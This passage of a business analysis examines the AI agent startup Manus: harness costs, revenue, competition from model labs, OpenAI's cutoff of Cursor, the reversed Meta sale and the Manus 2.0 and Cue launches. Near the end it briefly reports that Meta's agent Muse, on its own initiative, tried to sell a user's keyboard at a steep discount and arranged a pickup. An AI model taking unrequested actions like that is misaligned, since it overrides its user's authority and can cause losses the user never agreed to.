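None of these comparisons includes Manus's harness. They make it plausible that a good harness adds a lot on tasks like GAIA's, with some models, and rather little on programming, spreadsheets and data analysis. A startup also can't assume that continually revising its harness will help. Liu and Han cite a study in which 35 consecutive releases of one harness, all tested with the same model, brought no significant improvement and nearly doubled token use.

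### Cost and Cascade

Harnesses differ more reliably in cost, although the size of the difference also depends on the model. In Liu and Han's tests, the most expensive harness cost less than 10% more than the cheapest with some models, but three to four times as much with another. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one harness and 2.6 million in another. Liu and Han trace such differences to the instructions and tool descriptions that a harness sends at every step, how much history it keeps, and how many steps the model takes.

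Cascade, the framework behind Manus 2.0, brings in specialised abilities only when a project needs them, so that irrelevant tools don't get in the way.

For the hypothetical company with 100,000 subscribers, the 32% saving that Butterfly Effect reported from one test set-up would cut the cost of a $1.50 task to $1.02. At 20 tasks a month, the company would keep $19.60 of each $40 subscription instead of $10. If the saving holds for ordinary tasks, that is a large gain from harness work alone. But the test compared Cascade with Manus's previous system, so it doesn't show that Manus is cheaper than its competitors. A saving of this size is also well within the range that Liu and Han found between existing harnesses.

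### What the revenue shows

Xiao's best evidence that Manus solves people's problems is that they pay for it. Asplund's *Manus at $90M/year* gives Sacra's estimate of $90 million in annualised revenue by August 2025, five months after the launch. The company announced in December that it had passed $100 million. Sacra's later estimates are $127 million for the end of 2025 and $450 million for June 2026.

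This is strong evidence of demand, because OpenManus was free for the whole period and people who wanted Claude could subscribe to it directly. But Manus grew fastest in the first half of 2026, and it was part of Meta for most of that time, so Meta may have contributed to the June figure.

Revenue doesn't show whether Manus makes money. At $450 million a year, it takes in $37.5 million a month. If it spent three quarters of that on models, as the hypothetical company did before its supplier's price cut, about $9 million would be left for all its other expenses. Extra users mainly generate API calls, which Sacra gives as the reason Manus's marginal costs are low. But Manus pays for those calls, and Sacra lists higher API prices as a risk to its margins. Sacra gives no figure for those margins.

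Wang thought agents could escape this by charging for the value of their work, perhaps $2,000 or even $20,000 a month, because they compete with human labour. Manus's top individual plan costs $199 a month. Manus will struggle to charge close to a freelancer's rates while its agent completes about one freelance project in 34 to a professional standard.

Sacra also doesn't say how many subscribers stay. If 5% cancel each month, 54% of today's customers will still be paying in a year, compared with only 14% if 15% cancel. A company could report the same revenue in either case if enough new people kept signing up, but at the higher cancellation rate it would have to replace most of its customers every year, in a market where the alternatives keep getting better.

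## Can a startup survive when the model labs enter its market?

Xiao argues that people who expect the labs to win everything reason too linearly. In 立委's summary of the Tencent News interview, Xiao gives the example of Baidu, the Chinese search company. Baidu had the best algorithm engineers, so by what Xiao calls logical reasoning it should also have won in recommendations, which means choosing what each user sees next, but ByteDance won. Xiao tells founders to use game theory, the study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. A new player can change the rules for everybody, and one move in chess may lead the opponent to change their whole strategy.

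ByteDance's example shows that the strongest company in one field can lose in a neighboring one, but it is a poor comparison for Manus because ByteDance wrote its own recommendation algorithms. If ByteDance had rented them from Baidu, Baidu could have raised the price or stopped supplying them once it saw sales grow. ByteDance's success is therefore a good reason not to extrapolate from today's rankings. It may also be a reason to own the core technology, which Xiao advises against.

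The chess comparison has a similar problem, because an opponent may change strategy by copying the other player. After Manus launched, every lab could see that people wanted a general agent.

### Whether the labs cared

Rohit Krishnan, who writes the newsletter Strange Loop Canon, made a similar but distinct argument to Xiao's in ChinaTalk's discussion the week after the launch. Krishnan thought nobody at the large labs cared enough about agents. OpenAI's o1 Pro couldn't take in documents and Claude couldn't search the web, partly because nobody had bothered to add these features. He suspected that many researchers would quit if a lab told them to spend a while building agents. He found the engineers' excuse for not building products, that next year's model will solve everything, "really seductive".

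This was a claim about the labs' motives in early 2025. Xiao's argument doesn't depend on it, since he expected the giants to catch up quickly. Krishnan himself hoped that Manus would push the labs to try harder.

The others in the discussion were less confident about the startup. Ball said that as an investor he would worry about the labs' next agents "steamrolling" Manus. Wang thought the labs could also stop companies like Manus by keeping their best models for their own products. Wang predicted that OpenAI would never sell o3 through its API, but OpenAI started doing so the following month.

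### A lab's choice

Xiao puts no numbers on any of this. The game below is not his, and its numbers are invented.

A lab earns 10 from selling model access to a startup. If the lab launches a competing agent, it loses that 10 and earns 30 from the agent's customers, but it has to move staff away from model research, which also costs something.

| Cost of diverting staff | Lab stays out | Lab enters | Better choice |
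|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 10 | 30 − 25 = 5 | Stay out |
| 20 | 10 | 30 − 20 = 10 | Either |
| 5 | 10 | 30 − 5 = 25 | Enter |

Krishnan was in effect saying that the lab's cost of entering was above 20. The startup can't keep it there, and its own success may make entering more attractive. If a popular launch shows that the market is worth 40 to the lab instead of 30, the lab earns 15 by entering even at a cost of 25, so it enters.

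The game also assumes that the lab loses the startup as a customer when it enters the market, but real labs often keep selling to companies they compete with. Suppose the lab keeps 6 of the 10 it originally earned from the startup. At a diversion cost of 25, it earns 30 + 6 − 25 = 11 by entering, slightly more than the 10 it earns by staying out. Continued sales make entry more likely, but they also leave the startup with a model to build on, so a higher chance of entry doesn't necessarily mean a lower chance of survival.

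### What the labs did

OpenAI already had Operator and Deep Research when Manus launched. In July 2025 it combined them in ChatGPT agent, which could browse, run code and produce documents, much like Manus. Zhang Tao, a co-founder of Manus and its chief product officer, described the team's reaction at an event the next day, according to a machine-made transcript published by Data Phoenix. The team had heard from friends at OpenAI that something was coming, but had expected an open model. They watched the demo videos, felt "really happy" and posted "welcome to the game".

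Zhang's explanation was that investors and journalists always ask a startup what it will do if a big company copies it, and that a big company's arrival shows the startup chose the right market. There was some bravado in this, but Manus did hold up for a while. Its revenue kept growing, and that October it beat ChatGPT agent on the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects. Still, Zhang's argument is more useful for persuading investors than customers, because someone who already pays for ChatGPT now has less reason to pay for Manus too.

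Zhang claimed no secret technology and said that a startup's only moat is working really fast. Someone at a frontier lab had estimated that Manus was six months ahead of other agents, but Zhang thought the lead was three months. A company with a three-month lead has to renew it about four times a year. By July 2026, the labs' best agents were well ahead of Manus on the freelance projects.

He also described what Manus was learning about its users. In Brazil about 90% of them used it on their phones, and many were small business owners making web pages to show customers. In Japan 40% of users edited the slides Manus made, compared with 20% worldwide. Early users had their best experiences with odd, one-off tasks, but they couldn't use Manus for those every day. So the company turned towards research, documents and presentations for office workers. This was probably a sensible way to keep subscribers,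 but it took Manus into the kind of work the labs wanted most.

Anthropic launched Cowork in January 2026, which applies the approach of its programming agent, Claude Code, to ordinary office work. A lab that already has a good programming agent doesn't need to divert many people to build a product like this. The game's diversion cost had therefore probably fallen a lot since Krishnan's remarks.

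In his September 2026 post, which 凤凰网 reproduces, Xiao points out that neither OpenAI's programming agent Codex nor Cowork existed when his team made Manus. That's a fair answer to anyone who thinks Manus copied them, but it doesn't help much with the question 钛媒体 asked the same day: if someone's usual AI can already do the job, why install another one and pay for a second subscription?

### How Cursor lost a supplier

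A lab can also hurt an application company by refusing to sell to it. On 28 August 2026 OpenAI told SpaceX, which had just bought Cursor, that it intended to end the contract under which Cursor used its models. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* proposes a shutoff date of 12 November, 76 days later, and says Cursor will get no new models before then. It isn't clear whether the shutoff went ahead on that day.

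OpenAI's stated reason was distrust of Elon Musk's companies. It wrote that Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought it, and that Musk had admitted under oath that his AI company xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. The Information's *OpenAI Pulls Its AI Models From SpaceX-Owned Cursor* treats the decision as an escalation of the feud between Musk and Altman. OpenAI presumably knew that Cursor competes with Codex, but doesn't mention it.

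The contract let OpenAI cancel within a limited period after Cursor changed owners. An application company can therefore lose a supplier by selling itself to the wrong buyer. Manus had taken the same risk eight months earlier by agreeing to join Meta, which trains its own models. At the time, Siegler (2025) wondered in *Manus: The Hands of AI Fate* whether Anthropic and Manus's other suppliers would keep serving it.

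Cursor had some protection against losing OpenAI's models. It was already offering Grok 4.5, which it built with SpaceXAI, according to *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (Constantin, 2026). Programmers could also keep using OpenAI's models in Cursor through their own API keys, although some features wouldn't work that way, according to *OpenAI is cutting Cursor off* (Popular AI, 2026). A person who wants Manus to make a presentation is much less likely than a programmer to have an API key.

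### Spare suppliers and open models

Manus's main defence is to buy models from several labs. Zhang said in July 2025 that three years earlier an application company could only use OpenAI's models, but could now pick the best model for each task at a reasonable price. It could also leave a lab that treated it badly.

Suppose Manus has three model suppliers, each with an independent 10% chance of cutting it off in a given year. The chance of losing all three is one in a thousand, but the chance of losing at least one is 27%, compared with 10% for a single supplier. Losing even one takes work to repair, since a harness that suits one model may do badly with another.

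The weak assumption here is that the labs would cut off a startup independently of one another, especially if the startup is from China. Anthropic announced in September 2025 that it would stop selling to companies more than half owned by firms from countries it doesn't serve, including China, wherever those companies operate. A person close to the Manus deal told 联合早报 that Chinese capital now dominates Manus's ownership. Manus was still using Claude in September 2026, and the rule may not apply to its mix of investors. But if Washington required all American labs to adopt a strict version of the rule, Manus could lose Claude, GPT and Gemini at once.

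Manus could then switch to open-weight models, which it can download and keep. The best of these are some months behind the best closed models, so switching would set Manus back by about that long. It would have a working product, probably better than the one it launched with, but its competitors would be using newer models.

Butterfly Effect has a reason to prepare for this anyway, because its planned Chinese edition will need Chinese models, and several of the best are open. But Xiao will still face suppliers that compete with him in China. 钛媒体 notes that Zhipu and Moonshot, two Chinese model makers, have their own agents too.

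### The sale to Meta and its reversal

An application company can also survive by joining a larger one. ByteDance reportedly offered $30 million for Xiao's company in early 2024, planning to absorb the team and technology into Doubao, ByteDance's AI assistant. Xiao refused, and by the end of the year a new funding round valued the company at nearly $100 million, according to ChinaTalk.

After Manus launched, the American investment firm Benchmark led a $75 million round in the company, which moved its headquarters to Singapore and its team out of China in July 2025. In December Meta agreed to buy it for more than $2 billion. Siegler cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that Manus was already seeking funding at a $2 billion valuation when Meta approached. Xiao was to report to Meta's chief operating officer instead of its AI research group, and Meta planned to keep selling Manus as a product.

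The Chinese government opened an investigation in early 2026 and barred Xiao and Ji from leaving the country. On 27 April the office that reviews foreign investments for security risks prohibited the purchase and ordered the companies to undo it. Browne (2026) argues in *What China's biggest entrepreneurs don't get* that Xiao had "switched sides" in Beijing's eyes. He had moved to Singapore, dismissed his staff in China and sold technology developed there to an American company. The government was not judging whether Manus could compete with OpenAI.

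Meta did not fight the order. *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that Meta shut Manus's staff out of its internal data systems from the beginning of June. Customers were affected in August. Manus said the law required it to delete some of the data they had created since 29 December. Stanciuc (2026) calculates in *China would not let Meta keep Manus* that they had 12 days to download their work. They could restore it from 25 August.

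Manus returned to independent operation under its original founders at the start of September, according to TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026). A source told 联合早报 that Tencent, Sequoia China and other investors raised the money to buy Manus's shares back from Meta. In October, Manus separately raised more than $500 million in new money in a round led by the private equity firm Boyu Capital and the investment firm IDG. The government has lifted the travel bans on Xiao and Ji.

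### Two ways to read the sale

Xiao's supporters see the sale as strong evidence for his case, because Meta could have copied Manus if it were as easy to copy as its critics said. Meta had its own models and engineers and plenty of money, but it still paid more than $2 billion for a company without a frontier model. This was nearly 70 times what ByteDance had offered less than two years earlier.

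But the sale is also awkward for Xiao's claim that application companies can stand on their own. If the *Journal*'s report is right, he had a realistic chance of raising money at about the same valuation and staying independent, and he sold anyway. Meta could offer access to customers that no investment firm has. TMTPost's analysis *Manus重新独立，Agent之战换了打法* says that less than two months after the purchase, Meta began adding Manus to the tool that more than 10 million advertisers use to manage their campaigns. WhatsApp Business and Instagram followed. Perhaps Xiao thought Manus needed that kind of help against the labs. He may also have wanted the money, or hoped an American owner would make the company's Chinese origins less of a problem.

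The later valuation of $4 billion doesn't settle the question. TMTPost calculates that Meta paid about 20 times Manus's annualised revenue, while $4 billion is only 8 to 10 times its annualised revenue in June 2026. Investors are paying more for the company, but only about 40 to 50% as much per dollar of revenue. One likely reason is that nobody yet knows how much of the revenue Manus gained inside Meta will last without it.

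Manus's independence also doesn't show that staying independent was the better business decision. Xiao decided to sell, but the Chinese government stopped him. In early 2025 he had said of geopolitics that "you can only treat it as an input". That was reasonable, but by his own game theory he should have treated Beijing as a player, because it could respond to his moves.

### Since independence

Within days of Manus's return to independence, Meta released Muse, a personal agent that makes plans, operates a browser, sends email and keeps working on a cloud computer after the user closes the app. TMTPost cites figures showing more than 3.4 million downloads in under three weeks. Meta also connected Muse to services such as Shopify and Slack and put it into WhatsApp and its smart glasses, whereas Manus has to win most of its users as individual subscribers.

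Butterfly Effect answered on 28 September with Manus 2.0 and a separate app, Cue. Manus 2.0 has the new Cascade framework and a shared workspace called Studio. If Manus edits an advertisement and chooses the wrong music, the user can replace the music on the timeline and hand the rest back to the agent. Tasks can also start automatically in response to events such as an incoming email.

Cue gives each agent its own email address, phone number, cloud computer and digital wallet, with a spending limit that the user sets. Several agents can work in one group chat. In the company's example of planning a launch event in New York, one agent looks for venues, another makes a shortlist and a third turns it into a presentation. An agent can also answer the phone for its user or order a meal. Xiao wrote that something with a phone number, email, payments, a computer and enough intelligence could perhaps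 be called a "person", and asked whether there should be group chats full of people and bots.

钛媒体 takes the near-simultaneous release of Muse and Cue as a sign that Xiao's team had seen months earlier where agents were going. This is plausible and, if true, would be good evidence for his claims about speed and product sense. But Manus was part of Meta for much of the time when both products must have been in development, so it is hard to tell who had the idea first. 钛媒体 itself concedes that the two products may be connected.

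The planned Chinese edition also faces a crowded market. 华侨网 lists office agents from Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance that are already gaining users through those companies' existing products. Tencent is therefore both an investor in Manus and a competitor. ByteDance, whose offer Xiao refused two and a half years earlier, now has its own agent.

Size hasn't solved every problem for the larger companies. 钛媒体 reports a video maker's complaint that Muse, on its own initiative, tried to sell his second-hand keyboard at a steep discount and arranged for the buyer to collect it. On 21 September Amazon blocked Muse from its website, calling it an unauthorised agent. Cue's agents will need permission from shops, restaurants and banks too. Manus will have to ask for it without Meta's bargaining power, but also without Meta's history of competing with many of those companies.
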